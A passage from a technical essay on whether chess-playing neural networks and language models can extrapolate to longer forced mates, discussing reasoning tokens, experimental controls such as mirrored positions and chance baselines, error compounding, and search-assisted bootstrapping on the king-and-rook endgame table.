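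The result suggests that these models rely heavily on how a position is written, although scoring a position is a different task from finding a mate, and boards with no pawns but many pieces are rare in real games. The same test would work on solved positions, because a mate in n without pawns or castling remains a mate in n when the board is rotated.

### Written moves as extra steps

A transformer language model has a fixed number of layers, so when it must answer immediately, it faces the same kind of limit as Leela's policy network. If it can write text before answering, it runs through all its layers again for every token, and each pass can build on the text so far. A 36-layer model that answers immediately can apply at most 36 layers in sequence. If it writes 100 tokens first, the limit rises to 101 × 36 = 3,636 layers, using the same weights.

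Writing out more moves is much like giving a recurrent network more iterations, and the original position stays in the prompt, which serves the purpose of recall. A language model trained only on short mates could in principle solve longer ones this way, if it had learned a step that it could usefully repeat.

Writing is a slower way to search, however. A recurrent network can update all 64 squares in one iteration and so work on several lines together, whereas a language model writes its lines one after another. For a model that already knows White's best moves, writing out every line against five Black replies at each turn takes the following number of moves:

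| | Lines | Plies per line | Moves to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in 2 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Mate in 3 | 25 | 5 | 125 |
| Mate in 4 | 125 | 7 | 875 |
| Mate in 5 | 625 | 9 | 5,625 |

Epoch AI allows a model up to a million tokens per puzzle, which is plenty for any of these puzzles. C1-4B writes an average of 178 tokens, which is too few to work through the mate in 3. It was trained on analyses of only four to ten sentences, so it learned to explain a move briefly rather than check every defence.

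Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better answers. In the C1 study, DeepSeek R1 wrote 14,442 tokens per puzzle and solved 14.6%, while Gemini 3 Pro wrote less than a quarter as much and solved 75.4%. Comparing different models is weak evidence of what the reasoning contributes. It would be more useful to know whether the same model writes more for a mate in 4 than for a mate in 2, and whether cutting its reasoning short lowers accuracy more on the longer mate.

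Token limits can also produce failures that look like a lack of skill. In October 2026, an outside audit of Epoch AI's benchmark found that several Claude configurations often ran out of tokens before submitting a move. The new version of the benchmark prompts a model to continue if it reaches its own output limit, and to answer immediately if it uses up the full token budget. If deeper positions take more writing, a tight limit would lower accuracy on those positions in particular.

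### Whether the written moves do any work

Extra text helps with depth only if the model uses it to calculate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes seven candidate lines before choosing its move. Five begin with the same knight move, and four of those five each continue with a different reply by Black. Calculating a forced win requires this branching, which the studies of Leela did not demonstrate. But in one line the model labels a capture by the queen as checkmate and then has Black's knight take the queen. A model that makes such errors could write down a refutation without recognising it.

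The video model of Razlighi and colleagues has a similar weakness, which they call wishful thinking. After a wrong first move, it tended to imagine a continuation that made the mistake look good. It drew the opponent's best reply in 51% of puzzles when its first move was correct, but in 29% when its first move was wrong. After a wrong first move, the reply it drew also left its own side's chance of winning 36 percentage points higher than the best reply would have. This is a serious fault in forced-mate puzzles, because proving a forced mate depends on finding the opponent's best defence.

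Ethan Tang raises a further doubt about C1-4B, because its reinforcement learning rewarded the final move and never checked the reasoning. He cites work by Valmeekam and colleagues in which models trained on incorrect or incoherent reasoning did as well as before or better. If the same is true in chess, a model's written analysis may improve its answers without describing how it reached them.

Grading the whole written line is one way to test the analysis itself. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) asked models to predict the full best line for 1,000 tactical puzzles. They counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

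| Model | First move without a mistake | Whole line without a mistake | Good first moves followed by a good line |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.5% | 35.6% | 67% |

QUEEN, the team's own model, finds more good first moves than the commercial models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol are somewhat more likely to follow a good first move with a sound line. A likely explanation is that QUEEN is a small language model connected to the internal values of a Leela network, so much of its skill at choosing moves may be in place before it generates any text. When the researchers removed the Leela network from an early version, the share of good first moves fell from 73.9% to 9.7%.

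Bhaskar and colleagues improved QUEEN with a procedure that resembles retrograde analysis. QUEEN generates explanations of the positions that follow three candidate moves, a second language model merges them into one explanation of the original position, and QUEEN trains on the result. Each round can therefore carry conclusions about later positions back to earlier ones. After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating had risen from 1,782 to 2,697, but Stockfish corrected and filtered the training examples throughout. The researchers also did not hold long wins out of training or sort their results by mate length.

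## What an experiment must control to measure extrapolation in depth

None of the chess studies described so far trained a network only on short forced wins and then tested it on longer ones that were alike in every other way. The results of an attempt to do this could still be misleading, because a network can solve deep positions without calculating further than it did in training, or fail on them for reasons unrelated to depth.

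### Solving deep positions without calculating further

Suppose White has a king on a1 and rooks on a3 and b4, and Black has only a king on g5. White mates in four moves. The rooks give check on a5, b6 and a7 in turn, then mate on b8. Each time, the rook further back moves up two ranks. A network trained only on the last two moves could learn this rule and play the whole mate in four without considering any of Black's replies.

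Scoring every move of the solution prevents a model from passing by using cues that give away only the first move, and it can change the result considerably. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025), a transformer chose Stockfish's preferred first move in 70.5% of ordinary Lichess puzzles but completed the whole solution in 58.8%. A model using the rook rule would still pass, however, because the rule gives the right move at every step. The test therefore also needs positions where the rule fails. For example, if Black's king stands on c5 instead of g5, it attacks the rook on b4, and the check from a5 loses that rook.

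The experimenter should also score the network against every defence, not just the one in the listed solution. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, a Grok model wrote the weights of a rook-ending network that checkmated a randomly moving king in 41.5% of 200 games. Against perfect defence, the network checkmated in 1% of games.

With so few pieces, an experimenter can check every defence exactly. The network always makes the same move in the same position, so it needs to run only once on each position with White to move. Let N(0) be the set of checkmates. A position with Black to move belongs to N(n) if it is already checkmate, or if both of these hold:

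- Black has at least one legal reply.
- After every reply, the network's own move leads to a position in N(n−1).

A position lost in d moves counts as solved if it belongs to N(d). The recursion for N(d) is the same as the one for forced mates, except that the network's single choice replaces White's best move.

Pretraining can also let a model solve deep positions without calculating. In the best-known smothered mate, White checks twice with a knight, gives up the queen next to Black's king, and mates with the knight on the fourth move. A language model that has read chess books may have memorized this sequence, so its success is weak evidence of how far it can calculate. Experimenters can control for this by starting from random weights or by using training data they can search for deep positions.

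That search has to compare positions rather than whole games, since different games often reach the same position. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used test games from a different month than its training games. Even so, 14.7% of the test positions also appeared in training, and most of these were from the opening. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in training.

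Mirrored copies cause a subtler problem. A position without pawns can have up to eight versions through rotation and reflection, all with the same depth. For example, with White to move, a white king on c6 and rook on h1 against a king on a8 is a mate in 2, and so is the mirror image, with the white king on f6 and rook on a1 against a king on h8. A split by exact depth therefore never puts one copy in the training set and another in the deep test set.

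Copies of a position can still land on both sides of a random split. The experiment needs random splits to measure accuracy on unseen shallow positions and to test the ceiling network, which trains on positions of every depth. Copies would inflate both scores, and an inflated ceiling would make the network trained on shallow positions look worse than it is. Keeping only one version of each position, as the king-and-rook table already does, prevents this.

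A test position beyond the depth cutoff can closely resemble a training position, even though it can't be an exact copy of one. In the rook ending, for example, a mate in 2 and a mate in 3 can look almost alike and both begin by bringing White's king closer. An experimenter can't remove all such near-duplicates, because every long win passes through shorter ones. A better control is to measure how much they help by scoring a baseline that copies the move from the most similar training position, as Razlighi and colleagues did with puzzles. The network's accuracy is evidence of more than this kind of copying only if it beats the baseline.

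### Failing on deep positions for other reasons

Material, meaning the pieces on the board, is the easiest difference between shallow and deep positions to overlook. Suppose an experimenter pools the rook ending with the queen ending to get more positions. The longest queen win takes ten moves and the longest rook win takes sixteen, so every test position deeper than ten moves has a rook. A network trained mainly on queen positions could fail on these because the piece is different, and the experimenter could mistake that for a limit on depth.

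Mészáros and colleagues show how much material can matter. They removed from the training data every position in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Their transformer matched Stockfish's first choice in 56.3% of ordinary test positions, but in only about 30% of positions with such material. On puzzles, such material lowered the match rate only from 70.5% to 67.7%. A puzzle normally has just one good move, but a player with three queens may have many, so much of the larger drop may come from counting good moves as errors.

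Besides matching material, a test should therefore accept every move that keeps the fastest win. In the mate in 2 above, White can play king to b6 or king to c7. After either, Black has one legal move and the rook then gives mate.

Deeper positions may also offer more legal moves. A lone king has at most three moves in a corner and eight in the middle of the board. In the rook ending every checkmate happens at the edge, so short wins tend to leave Black fewer replies than long ones. If accuracy falls between depth 6 and depth 12, the cause could be the number of replies rather than the length of the win. Comparing positions with equal numbers of legal moves would separate the two effects.

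The number of legal moves also affects the chance baseline. White has 21 legal moves in the mate in 2 above and two of them are right, so a random choice succeeds 9.5% of the time. An ordinary position has about 30 legal moves on average, according to Ruoss and colleagues. If only one is right, a random choice succeeds about 3% of the time. The experimenter should calculate the chance baseline for each position and average it separately at each depth.

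Rare patterns are harder to match. A network may miss a mate in 4 that begins with a pawn promoting to a knight because that promotion was rare in its training data. An experimenter can check for this by adding some mates in 1 with the same promotion to the test. If the network misses those too, its failure on the mate in 4 isn't due to depth.

Research on length generalization, which tests models on longer inputs than they trained on, faces a similar difficulty because a longer input usually increases both the size of the problem and the number of steps needed to solve it. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, varied the two separately in mazes. One experiment lengthened the path while keeping 30 points in the maze, and another added points while keeping the path at nine steps. The networks that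 Viakhirev and colleagues trained on graph search did well on deeper problems of the same size, but what they had learned did not transfer to larger graphs. A test that increased depth and size together could have hidden their success on deeper problems.

The ceiling network helps control for differences that the experimenters didn't think to match, because it is tested on the same deep positions. But if it succeeds at depth 12 where the network trained on shallow wins fails, that failure might still come from a pattern or piece placement missing from the shallow training set, rather than from depth itself. The ceiling network therefore complements the other controls but can't replace them.

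### A worked split of the king-and-rook table

The king-and-rook ending avoids several of these problems because the material never changes, the labels are exact, and the table is small enough to test on almost every deep position. Bain and van Hoff's counts are all for positions with Black to move, and a cutoff of eight moves divides them as follows.

| | Positions | Share of all lost positions |
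|---|---|---|
| Lost in 0 to 8 moves | 3,809 | 15% |
| Lost in 9 to 16 moves | 21,451 | 85% |
| All lost positions | 25,260 | 100% |
| Drawn | 2,796 | |

Asking the network only whether Black is lost would not test extrapolation in depth here. Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko point out in *Search Versus Knowledge* that Black draws only when the position is stalemate or Black can capture the rook. A network could therefore learn to check Black's immediate moves and be right at depth 16 as well as at depth 1.

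| Network's answer | Strategy that needs no long calculation | Score on positions lost in 9 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or drawn | Check for stalemate or a capture of the rook | 100% |
| Number of moves to mate | Always answer fourteen | 21% |
| White's next move | Choose a legal move at random | Low, and known exactly for each position |

White's next move is the best of the three, but the table has Black to move, so the experimenter has to build White's decisions from it:

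1. From each lost position, play every legal Black reply. Look up every position White can then reach, and mark as correct all the moves that lead to the smallest depth. A position lost in eight gives White a mate in at most eight, so this never produces a deeper decision. The 27 checkmates produce no decisions, which leaves 3,782 shallow positions to build from.
2. Keep one version of each mirrored decision, and remove repeats that arise from different Black positions.
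3. Train the first network on decisions of depth 1 to 8. Hold back a tenth of them to measure in-distribution accuracy and to choose the learning rate and other settings.
4. Train the ceiling network on the same number of decisions, drawn from depths 1 to 16. Leave the deep ones it trained on out of the test for both networks.
5. Test both networks separately at each depth from 9 to 16. Repeat the whole experiment from several random starting points.

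Choosing settings in the third step by their accuracy on deep positions, as Labovich did with hard puzzles, would let the test set influence the network. The fifth step should grade each decision by its own depth, because after a weak Black reply, a position lost in 9 may leave White with a mate in 6, and the network may have trained on that exact decision.

A recovered-gap score then compares the two networks at each depth d:

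R(d) = (S(d) − B(d)) / (C(d) − B(d)),

where S is the accuracy of the network trained on shallow positions, C is the accuracy of the ceiling network, and B is a baseline. The formula is that of performance gap recovered (PGR), with a baseline in place of the weak supervisor.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose that at depth 12 the first network finds a fastest move in 40% of decisions, the ceiling network does so in 90%, and a random legal move is right in 10%. Relative to random play, the first network has recovered 30 of 80 percentage points, or 38%. But if a simple rule such as "bring the king closer whenever the rook is safe" is right in 35% of decisions, the network has recovered only 5 of the 55 points between the rule and the ceiling, or 9%. The experimenter should report both figures.

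If R(d) is close to 100% at depth 9 and falls to zero by depth 12, the network generalizes only slightly beyond its training depths. If R(d) stays high up to depth 16, the network has learned something that doesn't depend on the length of the win. That might be calculation or a very good rule of thumb. Examining the network's internals, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela, would help distinguish the two.

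A score near zero at depth 9 could result from unfamiliar piece placement rather than the added depth. The training positions, all lost within eight moves, probably seldom have Black's king in the centre of the board, so a network with separate weights for each square might have learned almost nothing about a king on d4. The experimenter can count how often each piece stands on each square in training, and report a second score for the deep positions in which every piece stands on a square it often occupied there.

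### How errors build up with depth

Even a network that has learned the right step may fail on long wins, because small errors compound. To confirm a mate in n, the network has to judge, after each Black reply, whether White can still mate within n−1 moves. If Black has ten replies and the network judges each one correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all ten right with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82.

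If the network reaches each of those ten verdicts by judging ten further replies, the number of judgements grows tenfold with every move.

| Moves of calculation | Judgements that must all be right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 82% |
| 2 | 100 | 13% |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 2 in a billion |

These are the chances of recognising a true win when White's best moves are already known. Errors also produce false wins. Suppose White has twenty moves, and each leaves Black ten replies, exactly one of which escapes. The network accepts a given move only if it misjudges that one reply and gets the other nine right, which has a probability of about 1.7%. The chance that it accepts at least one of the twenty moves is 29%.

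This calculation assumes that the network's errors are independent, which is doubtful because ten replies to the same move lead to similar positions. In the extreme case, its answers for all ten depend on a single feature they share, so it gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. It is then right about the whole set 98% of the time, however many replies there are.

*Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* (2004) describes models in which every position is either won or lost and the evaluations at the end of the search contain random errors. As the search gets deeper, the chance of misjudging the starting position approaches 50%, so searching further makes the program worse. Real chess programs, however, improve with deeper search. The first explanation was that neighbouring positions have similar values.

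Sadikov and colleagues tested this on the king-and-rook table. They added random noise to every exact depth, then used search to carry the noisy values back towards the starting position, two plies at a time. The depth estimates improved little, and some got worse, even though neighbouring positions in this ending have similar depths. The estimates became too optimistic because White always picks the move with the smallest number, and the smallest of several noisy numbers tends to be too small.

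This optimism affected all of White's moves about equally, so it hardly changed their order. Once Sadikov and colleagues corrected for it, the estimates did improve with search, and so did White's play, up to a limit that depended on the noise. When the typical error was a quarter of a move, White played almost perfectly without searching, but when it was five moves, White couldn't give mate within the fifty moves allowed. A network might therefore estimate depths badly and still choose moves well, which is another reason to grade its moves.

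Errors also multiply along a line of play, so the experimenter should report accuracy on single decisions alongside accuracy on whole wins.

### Labelling the next depth with a search

A program can use a network trained on wins of up to eight moves to label mates in 9. It tries every White move and every Black reply, and runs the network on the resulting positions. If the network classifies every position that can follow some White move as a win within eight, the program labels the original position a mate in 9 and records the move. The network then trains on these labels, and the program uses the updated network to label mates in 10. Eight rounds would take the network from depth 8 to depth 16 without exact labels beyond depth 8.

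This procedure is search-assisted bootstrapping. It resembles retrograde analysis with a network in place of the table, and it could be useful when nobody can supply deep labels. But the program carries out the recursion, and the network only has to learn each new layer of answers. A network that cannot calculate at all could succeed by storing those answers, much as Claude Opus 5's lookup networks stored the solved table. Success at depth 16 would therefore not show that the network had extrapolated. Success with a two-ply search added at test time would not show this either, because the search supplies the extra move.

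Lee and colleagues studied a version without search. They trained small transformers on correct answers up to some level of difficulty, had each model label slightly harder problems, trained it on those labels, and repeated the process. Models that started with additions of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first, reached 100 digits with almost perfect accuracy. They did this through a series of small extrapolations, with more training after each one.

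The chain can fail if the labels contain too many errors. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche, in which wrong labels at one level reduce accuracy at the next, which produces more wrong labels. On multiplication, models first trained on numbers of up to five digits solved only 13.7% of six-digit by six-digit problems after seven rounds. Further rounds did not correct the old mistakes, and a model's accuracy on the problems it had mislabelled fell as it kept training on them.

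Voting among models prevented much of the damage. Lee and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points and kept a label only when at least four agreed. On multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the labels kept by the vote were correct. In mazes, requiring three models to agree worked about as well as checking the path with a program.

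The same filter would suit chess networks, whether or not they use a search to label positions. But it might discard the harder positions at each depth, so the experimenter should count the positions it keeps and check whether they have fewer legal moves or more familiar patterns than those it discards. The exact table makes this easy and also gives the true error rate of the labels in every round.

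In either scheme, the network's accuracy at depth n+1 measures extrapolation only if the experimenter tests the network without search and before it trains on any labels from that depth. Suppose a network tested this way finds the right move in 20% of mates in 9, then in 95% after training on its search-assisted labels for them. Only the 20%, compared with the baseline and the ceiling, is evidence of how far the network can extrapolate on its own.
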